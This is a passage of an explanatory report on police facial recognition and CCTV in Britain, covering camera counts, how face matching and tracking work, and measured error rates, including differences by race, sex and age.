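# Facial Recognition on Britain's CCTV Cameras and the Tracking of People from Camera to Camera

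## Recording, matching, locating and tracking: four different things

Closed-circuit television (CCTV) means video cameras whose pictures go to a limited set of viewers or recorders, whether the owner is a council, a railway, a shop or a householder. Facial recognition is software that compares one picture of a face with others and scores how alike they are. Most British town centres have had CCTV since the 1990s, and police forces are now adding facial recognition, usually on cameras they set up for the purpose.

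People who argue about this often move straight from the number of cameras to the idea that the state can follow anyone through a city. A good deal has to happen in between. A camera that films a street does not identify the people in it, and software that picks a wanted man out of a crowd does not record where he goes next. It helps to separate four steps:

1. Recording: a camera films a place and stores the video.
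2. Matching: software compares a face in the picture with a list of known faces and finds one that is close enough.
3. Locating: the match, together with the camera's position and clock, puts a particular person at a particular place and time. Navigators call such a point a fix, and the word is useful here.
4. Tracking: someone joins many fixes into a record of where the person went.

### One walk, four steps

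An imaginary woman leaves a railway station at 9:10, walks down a high street and goes into a clinic at 9:25. Four cameras film her: one at the station exit, one over a shop door, one on a lamp post and one across the road from the clinic.

After the first step there are four video files, probably with four owners. Each shows a woman in a green coat at a known place and time, but none contains her name. Anyone who wants to find her must know roughly where and when to look, get the files and watch them. On most days nobody has a reason to, and after a few weeks the owners record over the video.

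Now suppose that the camera on the lamp post belongs to the police and feeds face-matching software. The High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe how this works in London in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. The software turns her face into a list of numbers called a biometric template, then computes how similar it is to the template of each person the police are looking for that day. If a similarity score passes a threshold the police have set beforehand, the software raises an alert. This only works if she walks through what the police call the zone of recognition, the area in which the camera gets a good enough picture of a face. That area is generally smaller than the camera's field of view, so the camera can film her without the software being able to match her.

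What the police learn at this second step depends on whether she is on their list. If she is not, and the software makes no mistake, it deletes her template at once, and the officer watching the screen sees her face only as a blur. The police then know that a passer-by was not on their list, but not who she was. The video may stay on file for up to 31 days. If she is on the list, perhaps because her family has reported her missing, an officer sees her live picture beside the stored one and decides whether the match is good and whether to approach her. The software sometimes misses people who are on the list and sometimes flags people who are not.

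A match on its own only puts a name to a picture. If a stranger sends the police an undated photograph of the woman, a match gives them her name but not her whereabouts. A match from the lamp-post camera also gives her location, because the police know where the camera stands and the match happens as she passes. This is the third step, locating, and the police now have a name, a street and a time, 9.17. Under the policy of the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, the stated purpose of live matching is to locate people, and one sighting is enough for that. An officer nearby walks over and speaks to her, which usually interrupts her walk to the clinic, at least for a while.

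Tracking, the fourth step, requires her to pass more than one camera. If all four cameras could match her face, and somebody kept and combined the results, the record would show her at the station at 9.10, the shop at 9.14, the lamp post at 9.17 and the clinic door at 9.25. No single camera would record the whole journey, but anyone reading the combined record could infer that she came by train and went straight to that particular clinic. If she made the same journey every Tuesday for six weeks, the record would suggest a course of treatment without anyone having to open her medical file.

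The steps do not have to come in this order. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives the example of police software that searches hundreds of hours of high-street CCTV for the route of someone wanted for a violent offence, using the colour and style of a jacket. This produces a track without any face match. A detective can do the same by eye. Deciding that a person on one camera is the person on another is called re-identification, and it works with or without a name. But one good face match at any point along the track puts a name to all of it. The woman in the green coat could pass three cameras too poor to match her face and still leave a named record of her journey if a fourth camera was good enough to match it and her coat was distinctive enough to link the footage.

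Tracking cars from camera to camera is much easier than tracking people by their faces or clothes. Automatic number-plate recognition (ANPR) reads and stores the plates of passing vehicles. Since every plate is unique and designed to be read, joining the sightings takes little more than sorting a table.

### Live, retrospective and officer-initiated use

British police match faces in three ways, which differ in when the search happens and which pictures the software searches.

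Live facial recognition (LFR) compares the face of everyone who passes a camera, in real time, with a watchlist, a set of face images of people being sought. The Met's policy ties each watchlist to the reason for the deployment. A list for a crime hotspot can include people wanted by the courts and people suspected of serious crimes, while a list for a place where missing people are likely to turn up includes those the Met is seeking. The force deletes each list within 24 hours.

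Retrospective facial recognition searches a stored image or recording against a database of faces after the event. An investigator might take a still from the shop's video and compare it with custody photographs, the pictures that police take of people they arrest. The Home Office consultation reports more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database. Some forces also have their own systems. If the police have never arrested the woman in the green coat, a search of custody photographs cannot correctly name her, however sharp the still.

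Officer-initiated facial recognition, which the police call operator-initiated, runs on a phone. An officer photographs someone in the street, and an app checks the picture against custody photographs so that the officer can identify the person without taking them to a police station. Big Brother Watch (2026), a campaign group, objects that people generally do not have to identify themselves to the police unless they have broken the law, and that the app lets officers get round this.

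The phone gives the officer only a name, since the officer is standing in front of the person and already knows the place and time. Live recognition shows where a person is now, which is why the police want it for making arrests. Retrospective search shows where a person was at an earlier time. It is the easiest of the three to use for tracking, because an investigator can repeat it on one recording after another without having known in advance whom to look for. This works only if the investigator can get the recordings, many of which belong to councils and shops.

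### Identification and verification

All three uses are forms of identification, in which the software compares an unknown face with many candidates to find out whose it is. Verification is the narrower job of checking whether a person is who she claims to be. An automatic passport gate does this by comparing the traveller's face with the single picture stored in her passport. Unlocking a phone with a face is also verification. The Data Protection Act 2018 covers both identification and verification, because it defines biometric data as data that "allows or confirms the unique identification" of an individual.

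Identifying people in the street is harder than the face matching most people know from passport gates and phones. Someone at a passport gate wants the match to succeed, stands still and looks at the camera, and the machine makes one comparison. Someone in the street has not claimed an identity and may not know the camera is there. If the watchlist holds 5,000 faces, the software compares each passer-by with all 5,000, and any of those comparisons could produce a false match because two people happen to look alike.

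A live deployment involves both identification and verification. The software identifies a person in the sense that it proposes a name from the list. An officer then compares the two pictures by eye to verify whether they show the same person.

### From town-centre cameras to fixed face matching

The Met put temporary cameras in Trafalgar Square in the 1960s, but CCTV became common in British town centres only in the 1990s, when councils installed cameras and control rooms to monitor them.

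Face matching followed within the decade. In early October 1998 the Met and Newham council in east London were about to start a six-month trial of a system called Mandrake, the first of its kind on British streets, as Bennetto reported in *Hi-tech aid boosts spy cameras* (1998). Burrell covered the launch on 14 October in *Face-recognition CCTV launched* (1998). According to *UK: Face-recognition CCTV in east London*, a notice from the civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, the scheme had 144 cameras in shopping centres, in underground stations and near schools, with 90 more planned for housing estates. The system was to compare passers-by with convicted criminals on the Met's database. In November a minister said in a written answer (Hansard, 1998) that the data protection regulator would shortly meet the force and the council to discuss safeguards. Newham's plan involved more cameras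 than most of the live matching British police have done since.

A national tool for retrospective searches has been available since 2014. The Met began using live facial recognition in 2016 and, after trials, made it fully operational in January 2020. South Wales Police was the other early user, and its deployments had reached the High Court by 2019 and went to the Court of Appeal in 2020. The Met's current policy dates from 11 September 2024.

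The Met mounted its live cameras on vans until October 2025, when it fixed cameras to lamp posts and other street furniture at either end of North End, a pedestrian street in Croydon, south London. It ran these until March 2026. Officers could watch the feeds from elsewhere, but the force switched the cameras on only when it had officers on the ground, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*. The Met also used live matching at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 and, for a few hours, at Heathrow Airport that November. By December 2025 ten forces in England and Wales had used live matching, and two were using the phone app.

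The rollout sped up in 2026. On 26 February the Mayor of London confirmed that the Met had a six-month pilot of around 100 handheld devices, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026). It is unclear when the pilot began, but by 20 November Big Brother Watch was responding to a Met announcement that 100 officers were trying the app on London's streets. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* reported that in June the force was planning fixed cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of the year. By August the Met and the British Transport Police, which covers the railways, were running trials at stations and shopping centres, according to Jaffer's *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (2026). Oxford Street is due to get its cameras in December, according to the Crow's Nest news digest *Met Police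 deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

Only the mounting of the Oxford Street cameras is permanent, so the digest could mislead by calling the cameras themselves permanent. Under the plan Computer Weekly described for the West End, the police activate the cameras only during deployments, with officers present, and can move them as crime moves.

On 4 November 2026 the government said it would introduce a law specifically on police facial recognition and create a watchdog to oversee it. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which set out the plan, also mentions £11 million of spending that will triple the number of live-matching vans for forces in England and Wales.

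### The distance from a fix to a track

North End shows the difference between locating someone and tracking them. The Met had cameras at both ends of the street. If the woman in the green coat had been on the watchlist and had walked the length of it without anyone stopping her, the police could have located her twice, a few minutes apart, which is about the shortest track possible. If she was not on the watchlist, the Met's policy required the software to delete her template immediately at the first camera, so the second would have had nothing to compare her with. On that street, the deletion rule and the decision to stop people instead of following them did more to prevent tracking than any shortage of equipment, though equipment might matter much more across a whole city.

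The claimants in the 2026 case asked the court to consider where permanent cameras might lead, and what would follow if the police linked live facial recognition to CCTV systems. Holgate and Farbey declined because the answer "would involve speculation". That is reasonable for a court ruling on a particular policy, but it leaves open which of the four steps Britain has reached and what separates locating people from tracking them.

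## How many cameras Britain has, and what density tells us

Common estimates of the number of CCTV cameras in Britain range from under two million to 21 million. Nobody has counted them all, and owners do not have to register them, so every total is scaled up from a small sample or an assumed ratio.

### From Putney to Cheshire

The best-known figure, 4.2 million, comes from two shopping streets in south-west London. McCahill and Norris (2002), in *CCTV in London*, surveyed 211 premises in Putney and found CCTV in 41% of them, with an average of 4.1 cameras where they could get a number. If 41% of the 251,000 London businesses registered for value added tax had 4.1 cameras each, the total would be 421,931. McCahill and Norris added an allowance for streets, transport, hospitals and schools, and reached what they called a "guesstimate" of 500,000 for London, or one camera for every 14 residents.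 Applying that ratio to a country of almost 60 million people gives 4,285,000.

The estimate assumes that Putney's chain stores and pubs are typical of all registered businesses in London, and that London is typical of the whole country. Channel 4's *FactCheck* (2008) pointed out that 49% of premises on Putney High Street had CCTV, compared with 34% on Upper Richmond Road, and that the total for London's businesses ranges from about 350,000 cameras to more than half a million depending on which street is used. Half a million cameras among 7.2 million people is one for every 14.4 people, and rounding that down to 14 added more than 100,000 cameras to the national figure. McCahill and Norris had called the London number a guess, but politicians and newspapers quoted the national one as fact for years.

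The next estimate came from a survey by Cheshire Police, who wanted detectives to know where to find footage. Community support officers visited businesses to ask what cameras they had and where the cameras pointed. According to The Sunday Times (Sri Lanka), the officers counted 12,333 cameras, most of them inside premises and only 504 of them run by public bodies. Of the private cameras, 9,766 had at least a fleeting view of somewhere the public or customers could go.

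Graeme Gerrard, the deputy chief constable, explained in IFSEC Insider's *ACPO CCTV lead challenges misconceptions over surveillance* (2011) how he turned this into a national figure. He took the wards his officers had mapped most thoroughly, in a mix that matched the country's split between town and countryside, and found 2.8 cameras per 100 people, which scales up to 1.7 million nationally. According to Security Buyer, he and his colleague Richard Thompson then added about 33,000 council cameras and 115,000 on public transport, for a total of 1.85 million.

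Gerrard's method is clearly better than the Putney one, since officers visited the premises and the sample included villages. But his rate of 2.8 cameras per 100 people is too high if the officers started with the busiest wards, as seems likely. Cheshire had about a million people, so the 9,766 cameras counted there come to just under one per 100, which would give the country about 590,000 private cameras. Gerrard had good reason not to use this lower rate, because the mapping was unfinished and the county total was therefore too low.

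### Estimates from the security industry

In 2013 the British Security Industry Association (BSIA), the trade body for security companies, instead estimated how many cameras different kinds of property, such as offices, warehouses, schools and car parks, would have, based on their number and floor area. IFSEC Insider's *UK CCTV* gives a low estimate of 4,059,000, a middle estimate of 4,895,000 and a high estimate of 5,935,000, which the BSIA thought very unlikely. The BSIA also estimated that private cameras might outnumber those of police and councils by 70 to 1. It described its figures as "open to challenge" in its report, quoted in Caton's *Private CCTV systems outnumber government cameras 70 to 1* (2014).

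The 7.3 million figure comes from Clarion Security Systems, a company that installs cameras, and isn't based on a new count, though it looks like an update of this work. Clarion's *How many CCTV cameras are in London?* (2022) cites the BSIA report for a ratio of one camera to 14 people, rising to one to 11 in the busiest areas. The company then assumes that the ratio had reached one to 11 across the whole country by 2022, because more homes and businesses had bought cameras. The one-to-11 ratio seems to come from the top of the BSIA's range, since LCCSA's *One surveillance camera for every 11 people in Britain, says CCTV survey* (2013), a press notice on a solicitors' association website, pairs it with the figure of 5.9 million.

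Clarion also miscalculated its total. It multiplied the UK population by 0.11 to get 7,371,903 cameras, but one camera for every 11 people means dividing by 11, which gives 6.1 million. The larger number appears in official documents, including the Scottish Government's *Public space CCTV*, which credits it to Clarion.

The 21 million figure also comes from the BSIA. In May 2022 the association launched a report by Anekanta Consulting that put the total at 21.1 million (Moore, 2022, *BSIA's Bigger Picture report underlines growing use of video surveillance*). The BSIA made the full report available to its members, so outsiders cannot easily check the method. Moore compares the total with six million in 2013, which was the BSIA's top estimate at the time and one it thought very unlikely. Measured from the BSIA's middle estimate for 2013, the number would have more than quadrupled in nine years.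 Pauline Norstrom, who wrote the 2022 report, told Security On Screen (*Adopting current technologies in AI & Surveillance*) that the total covers "professional" cameras and that 99% of them are in the private sector.

The largest of these estimates is about eleven times the smallest. Only two years separate Gerrard's 1.85 million from the BSIA's middle figure of 4.9 million, too short a time for the number of cameras to have grown 2.6 times, so most of that difference must come from definition and method. Channel 4 (2013) noted that Gerrard counted cameras likely to film the public, while the BSIA counted all cameras, including one in the back room of a jeweller's shop. The remaining factor of 4.3, from 4.9 million to 21.1 million, reflects both real growth and whatever Anekanta did differently, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two.

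Estimates can differ even more when people count different kinds of camera. Scott's *How many CCTV cameras are out there?* reports an event in Westminster at which a former deputy information commissioner spoke of one to four million cameras, while Nick Gargan, of the National Policing Improvement Agency, said the best estimates were 30,000 to 60,000. Gargan's range fits Gerrard's figure for council cameras in public places, so Gargan was probably leaving out cameras in shops and offices.

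### Council and police cameras

Public bodies have to answer freedom-of-information requests, so their cameras are much easier to count. For *Watching You, Funded by You* (2026), the technology review site Comparitech asked all 380 councils and 45 police forces for their numbers, and 356 councils replied. Councils had 1.9 cameras per 1,000 people in England, 2.4 in Wales, 2.5 in Northern Ireland and 3.6 in Scotland. Multiplied by each nation's population, those rates come to about 140,000 cameras. That is less than 1% of 21.1 million, which fits Norstrom's figure for the private share. The hardware retailer IronmongeryDirect asked councils a similar question in 2022 and got a total of 108,533.

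Many council cameras monitor housing rather than high streets. Hackney has more cameras than any other council, 3,281, but 1,998 of them monitor social housing. In Portsmouth, 2,239 of 2,413 monitor housing. The wording of a request can therefore greatly change the count. Comparitech lists 2,808 cameras for the London borough of Hillingdon, while Londonist's *These Are The London Boroughs With The Most Public CCTV Cameras* reports 1,170, based on separate requests that counted only cameras in public spaces.

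The police figures are also misleading because they include more than street cameras. Comparitech's total for the forces that replied is about 130,000, and the Met has the most, with 31,077. Officers wear 26,500 of the Met's cameras on their uniforms, another 4,000 are in police stations and 450 read number plates, which leaves very few that could be watching a street. Kent, with the second-highest number of body-worn cameras, has a similar mix. The City of London Police's rate of 48.9 cameras per 1,000 people is so high only because Comparitech divided 738 cameras by the business district's 15,100 residents, leaving out the commuters who fill it every weekday.

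Very few of these cameras match faces. Comparitech named five councils that had told it they used facial recognition. When Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) followed this up, Cambridgeshire, Blaby and Buckinghamshire said they did not use it. The other two had more of these cameras than Comparitech had found, with the function switched on in 130 in Preston and 193 in North Tyneside. North Tyneside runs watchlists on all 193, while Preston has a watchlist on only one, inside a council building. Seven police forces reported face-matching cameras to Comparitech, 15 at the Met and two to four at each of the others. Altogether that makes about 350, or one for every 400 council cameras in the country.

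### Is Britain the most watched country?

In 2004 The Independent called Britain "the most-watched nation in the world" and reported a belief that it had a fifth of all CCTV cameras. Channel 4 checked that claim in 2013 but could find no reliable worldwide total, without which Britain's share cannot be calculated. Guinness World Records still lists Britain under *Highest CCTV penetration (country)*, based on Gerrard's extrapolation from Cheshire, though it acknowledges that global figures are scant. Gerrard would not rank Britain first, because he had seen no estimates from other countries.

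CBS News later reported 2018 figures from the research firm IHS Markit that gave China one camera for every 4.1 people and the United States one for every 4.6. Britain's rank depends on which estimate of its cameras is used. An estimate of 21.1 million gives it one for every 3.2 people, more per person than either country, while Clarion's 7.3 million gives it one for about every nine, far fewer than either. The choice of estimate also changes the comparison with Denmark, which has about 1.5 million cameras for 5.9 million people. The Scottish Government's comparison uses Clarion's figure and makes Denmark more than twice as densely covered as the UK, but the BSIA's later figure would put the UK ahead.

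A city's rank depends on whether cameras are counted by area or by population, and on which cameras are included. The National's *Revealed* reports a comparison by the data firm Surfshark in which Chennai came first with 657 cameras per square kilometre, against 399 in London. Per 1,000 people, London has 67.5 and Chennai 25.5, because Chennai is much more crowded. For government cameras alone, PetaPixel's *These Cities Have the Most Surveillance Cameras in The World* (2025) puts Washington first in the world with 44 per 1,000 residents and Stockholm first in Europe with 22.4. North Ayrshire, the British council with the highest rate in Comparitech's survey, has 13.8. In Comparitech's *The world's most surveilled cities*, no British city is among the ten highest outside China.

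The evidence suggests that Britain does not have one of the world's highest numbers of cameras per person among those that public bodies control. It may well rank near the top if the count includes all cameras in shops, offices and warehouses, but nobody has shown this.

### Cameras visible from the road

To judge how well cameras can follow someone through a city, cameras per kilometre of road is a more useful measure than cameras per person, because pedestrians pass cameras as they walk along streets. *Surveilling Surveillance* (Sheng, Yao and Goel, 2021) estimated this density for 16 cities from Google Street View images.

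The three Stanford researchers trained software to spot cameras in street photographs, using places in San Francisco where a campaign group had already mapped them. The software's recall, the share of cameras it found, was 63% on test pictures. The researchers then picked 100,000 random points on each city's roads, took one photograph facing the roadside at each, and ran the software on it. People checked every detection and removed the street lamps and parking meters that the software had mistaken for cameras.

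In London this left 448 confirmed cameras. The average photograph showed 32 metres of one side of a road, so 100,000 photographs covered 3,200 kilometres of roadside. That is about 5.5% of London's total, which is twice the length of its 28,907 kilometres of road. Dividing 448 by 0.055 gives roughly 8,100 cameras, and dividing again by 0.63, to allow for those the software missed, gives about 13,000, or 0.45 per kilometre of road. Seoul had the highest density of the 16 cities at 0.95, Paris had 0.76, and London came eighth, just behind Tokyo. Washington, first in the world on PetaPixel's measure, had 0.23.

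The estimate of 13,000 is far below Clarion's 942,562 for London, which assumes one camera for every ten people. Part of the gap arises because most private cameras are indoors. But Sheng and colleagues also expect their method to undercount, because it misses cameras hidden from the road and most doorbell cameras, which are too small to show up in the photographs. They estimated 10,100 cameras in New York, where the police reportedly had access to 18,000.

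The London figure has some particular weaknesses. The 63% recall comes from San Francisco alone, and if the software found only half of London's cameras, the total would be about 16,000. Because of a coding error, the researchers used the oldest photograph from 2015 onwards at each point instead of the newest, as intended, so the estimate describes London several years ago. Seoul's photographs could date back as far as 2007, which makes comparing the two cities even less reliable. The comparison with Paris is not quite fair either, because the Paris boundary covers 106 square kilometres of dense inner city, while London's covers 1,572, much of it suburb. Photographs also cannot show whether a camera works, who owns it or whether anyone keeps the video.

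### A three-kilometre walk

If cameras are scattered at random along London's roads, at 0.45 per kilometre, a three-kilometre walk passes 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 cameras on average. The chance of passing none is exp(−1.35), or 26%, so the chance of passing at least one is 74%.

Most of those cameras only record. If one in a hundred could match faces, the average number passed would fall to 0.0135 and the chance of passing at least one to 1.3%. Tracking someone takes at least two sightings, which would be much less likely still.

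| Cameras able to match faces | Average number on the walk | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.35 | 74% | 39% |
| One in ten | 0.135 | 13% | 0.8% |
| One in a hundred | 0.0135 | 1.3% | 0.009% |

On these assumptions, about one walk in 11,000 would pass two face-matching cameras. The assumed figure of one in a hundred is high for a national average, because the known figure for council and police cameras is nearer one in 400.

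Cameras are unevenly spread, however. In the American cities that Sheng and colleagues studied more closely, a photograph from a mixed-use area was more than three times as likely to show a camera as one from a residential area. Imagine that half of all walks go through quiet streets with 0.1 cameras per kilometre and half through busy ones with 0.8. The average is still 0.45, but the chance of passing a camera is 26% on the quiet walks and 91% on the busy ones, so the overall chance drops from 74% to 58%. People also walk more in busy places than a random choice of roads would suggest. The woman in the green coat passed four cameras in a quarter of an hour because she was walking from a station down a high street.

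Face-matching cameras are even more clustered. Over a third of Preston council's cameras have the function switched on, while most councils report none. The police choose sites where many people pass, as the Met did when it put cameras at both ends of North End. Coverage is the share of journeys that pass a camera that can be used for face matching. Density is a poor guide to it, because one camera at a station exit can cover more journeys than a hundred on side streets. This also matters to the legal dispute over how much of London the police may cover, since cameras on a small share of the streets can film a large share of the people.

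The 0.45 figure leaves out cameras in shops, stations and buses, which are many of the cameras people pass on an ordinary day. The often-repeated claim that a Londoner appears on 300 cameras a day comes from a fictional journey that Norris and Gary Armstrong wrote in the late 1990s. Gerrard tested the claim on real people's journeys and counted between 42 and 101 cameras, with an average of 68. Most were at work or in shops, or caught only a glimpse of the person.

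A walker who knows where the cameras are can try to avoid them. *Proportionate surveillance* (2017), a post on a British government blog, describes how the artist Maarten Inghels took several months to find a route across Antwerp that no camera covered.

Most people take the same route again and again, so the 1.3% chance applies to each regular route rather than to each day's commute. About one regular route in 75 would have a face-matching camera on it, and anyone who used that route daily would pass the camera every day it was running.

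## What a face match is, and how often it is wrong

Face-matching software can fail to recognise someone who passes the camera, because two pictures of the same person can look different. It can also raise an alert for the wrong person, because strangers can look alike.

### From a frame of video to an alert

The software first searches each frame of video for faces. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, notes that on a busy street the software may have to skip some frames, or some faces in a frame, to keep up. Mansfield works at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, and the study tested NeoFace, the NEC product that the Met and South Wales Police were using.

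NeoFace then checks whether each face is good enough to use. It scores how reliably it has detected the face and how squarely the face is turned to the camera, and it measures the distance between the eyes in pixels. It stops processing faces that fall below the minimum settings.

A neural network, which is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, turns each remaining face into a template. Developers run the network on photographs of a great many people and adjust its numbers until two pictures of the same person give similar templates and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. Nobody chooses the features by hand, so a single number in a template does not usually stand for anything as simple as the width of a nose.

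A common way of comparing two templates, a and b, treats them as arrows in a space with hundreds of dimensions and measures how closely they point the same way:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Companies put their scores on different scales, so NeoFace's default threshold is 0.60 while the system in Essex uses 55. A live system raises an alert only for the best-scoring face on the list. A retrospective search can run without a threshold, in which case it returns a ranked list of candidates even if the person is not in the database.

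An officer who checks a live alert by eye can easily misjudge it. Policing Insight reports error rates of up to 32.5% and 34% on two standard tests in which people judge whether two side-by-side pictures show the same person. According to evidence submitted to the UK Parliament, most people match unfamiliar faces poorly and believe the task is easier than it is. False alerts are also unusually hard to judge, because the software picked the two faces for their likeness. Speaking to the person is a better check, but Shaun Thompson, one of the claimants in the 2026 case, was still stopped for 30 minutes, according to South West Londoner.

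### Why the usable zone is smaller than the view

An adult's eyes are about 6.3 centimetres apart. In Mansfield's London tests, NeoFace required at least 60 pixels between them, or roughly 950 pixels per metre. High-definition video is 1,920 pixels wide, so a high-definition camera can meet that minimum only where its view is no more than about two metres across. Doubling the resolution extends this to four metres. A high-definition camera filming a high street 20 metres wide would get about six pixels between the eyes. Adding face-matching software to an ordinary town-centre camera would often achieve little, unless the camera zooms in on a doorway or a narrow strip of pavement.

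The angle of the face also affects recognition. When Mansfield tested the system in Cardiff in August 2022, the cameras failed in 33°C heat. The police replaced them with a single camera, without the usual fine-tuning, and the faces it captured were smaller and turned further from the lens. The software recognised significantly fewer people until the testers lowered the minimum face size to 40 pixels and accepted faces at a wider angle. However, the looser settings also let in some poor pictures, which match strangers more easily.

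Bright sun can leave the eyes in shadow or reflect off glasses. Among the still photographs in the test, most correct matches with unusually low scores had one of these faults.

NeoFace missed more people in crowds. It found 91% of the listed people who passed when up to 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, and 85% when it was busier. On the most crowded day, it found 91% of people taller than 170 centimetres but only 77% of shorter people, presumably because other people blocked the camera's view.

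### Two kinds of error

The true positive identification rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom the software correctly flags when they pass. The false positive identification rate is the share of people not on the list who trigger an alert. Raising the threshold lowers both, so the police get fewer false alerts but miss more of the people they are looking for.

To measure these rates, Mansfield sent 405 people, mostly hired extras and some police cadets, through the crowds at five live deployments in July and August 2022. Three were on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. The walkers passed the cameras about 4,000 times and scanned a badge after each pass to record who had walked by and when. The testers later compared the video with a list of 178,000 custody pictures plus the walkers' own photographs. They then repeated the comparison without the walkers'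 photographs, so any alert for a walker had to be false.

| Threshold | Listed people found | False alerts, list of 178,000 | Estimate for a list of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | None | Under 0.004% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | Under 0.004% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.60, relaxed face settings | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |

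The best-known results come from the relaxed settings at 0.60. NeoFace found 89% of listed people and falsely flagged an estimated one passer-by in 6,000 (0.017%) with a list of 10,000, and one in 60,000 (0.002%) with a list of 1,000. Mansfield calculated the rates for these shorter lists by scaling down the result for a list of 178,000. Earlier versions found only about 72% of listed people and falsely flagged one passer-by in 1,000 with lists of 2,000 to 4,000.

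The 89% is probably higher than the police can expect on an ordinary day. The walkers had instructions to go through the zone of recognition and not to look down at their phones. Their photographs on the list were at most a day or two old, while a custody picture may be years old.

### False alerts on the street

The Met now uses a threshold of 0.64. At that threshold, the 2022 walkers triggered no false alerts, but the software missed 21% of the listed people who passed. If each of the four cameras on the walk from the station to the clinic independently missed the woman in the green coat at that rate, all four would recognise her on only 39% of her walks.

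False alerts have become rare, according to the Met's own figures. On 6 January 2026 its cameras in Ilford, east London, scanned an estimated 18,285 faces in six hours against a watchlist of 16,843. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 12 alerts that day, all correct. A motion in the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 12 false alerts from more than three million faces, or about one in 250,000.

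Officers can count false alerts because they usually find out when an alert is wrong. But they don't know how many wanted people walk past without triggering an alert, so street records cannot give a true positive rate.

Press reports often give false alerts as a share of all alerts instead of a share of faces scanned. South West Londoner, for example, reports that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. This share depends heavily on how many people on the watchlist pass the cameras. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones. That makes 100% of alerts false, but the rate of false alerts per face was slightly lower than the Met's. Big Brother Watch called the results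 "laughable", which is fair if the aim was to find people, but the results do not show that the software often flags strangers. They also do not show whether the software missed people on the watchlist or none of them passed.

### What happens as the list grows

Each face added to a list gives every passer-by another chance of resembling someone on it. With the relaxed settings at 0.60, Mansfield's test produced 12 false alerts from about 4,000 passes against 178,000 pictures. That is about 1.7 false matches per 100 million comparisons, over about 712 million comparisons.

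If every comparison has the same small chance p of a false match, independent of the others, then someone who is not on a list of N faces triggers a false alert with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is close to p × N when p × N is small.

At the laboratory error rate, software checking 1.7 million passers-by against a list of 15,537 faces would make 26 billion comparisons and raise about 450 false alerts. That list is slightly shorter than the one in Ilford, and 1.7 million is a little over half the number of people the Met scanned in 2025. The Met recorded 12 false alerts that year. If its lists averaged 16,000 faces, it had about one false match per four billion comparisons. The laboratory rate is nearly 70 times higher.

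The higher threshold probably explains most of the difference, since the test found no false alerts at 0.64. Poor pictures may explain some of the rest, because the software cannot make either a correct or a false match from a face that is too small or turned too far away. A system can therefore produce very few false alerts and still miss many of the people on its list.

The rates look very different if the list contains everyone in London, about nine million people:

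| Faces on the list | Passers-by falsely matched, laboratory rate at 0.60 | Passers-by falsely matched, Met's 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| 16,000 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 9 million | 1 in 7 (14%) | 1 in 440 |

During one of the 2022 tests on Oxford Street, 35,000 people walked past in a day. With that many people, a system using the full list would wrongly match about 4,900 of them at the laboratory rate, or about 80 at the Met's rate.

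Many of those people would still be correctly identified, because a Londoner's own picture would also be on the list and would normally score highest, and a live system reports only the top match. Errors would mostly occur when a person's own picture scored too low, as it did on 11% of passes in the test. If those misses were independent of false matches, about 1.5% of passers-by, or one in 65, would be recorded under someone else's name. That may be tolerable for finding one missing person, but a system that logged everyone's movements would steadily mix up people's records. Visitors who were not on the list would be misidentified at the full 14% rate.

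However, the comparisons are not really independent. Only seven people caused the 12 false alerts in Mansfield's live test, whereas if the alerts had been spread at random among the 405 people, almost all would have been caused by different people. In the retrospective part of the study, one person scored above 0.60 against five different strangers, and Mansfield could not find out why. Probably fewer than 14% of people would therefore trigger a false alert, but those who did would trigger them repeatedly. A list of the whole population would also include everyone's close relatives. The one pair of identical twins in the test scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, as high as two pictures of the same person usually do.

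### Differences by race, sex and age

In Mansfield's test, Black people were more likely than others to trigger false alerts at low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 people falsely matched were Black, although Black walkers made only 29% of the passes. At 0.60, the test found no statistically significant difference, but only seven people were falsely matched, too few to reliably distinguish a real difference from chance. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above, where false alerts are rare for every group.

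The software also found 83% of the listed Black women who passed, compared with 90% of everyone else. A gap that large had a 5.1% probability of arising by chance, just above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. The software found 93% of people over 42 and 84% of those under 21, partly because most of the youngest walkers came on the most crowded day.

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged by the Met's cameras in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Officers did not stop four of the ten. Even if 40% of the people passing the cameras had been Black, the chance that eight or more of the ten would be Black was about 1%. The software may not be the only cause. False matches are usually between people of the same race and sex, so a Black passer-by has more chances of a false match if the watchlist contains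 many Black faces.

The largest measured differences are in the software that searches the Police National Database, made by the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested it on still photographs of the same walkers, against about 180,000 custody pictures. The APCC (2025), which represents police and crime commissioners, responded to the findings when they came out on 5 December 2025. When the right person was in the database and the testers set no threshold, the software put that person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The trouble came with people who were not in it:

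| Person searched for | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.8 | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
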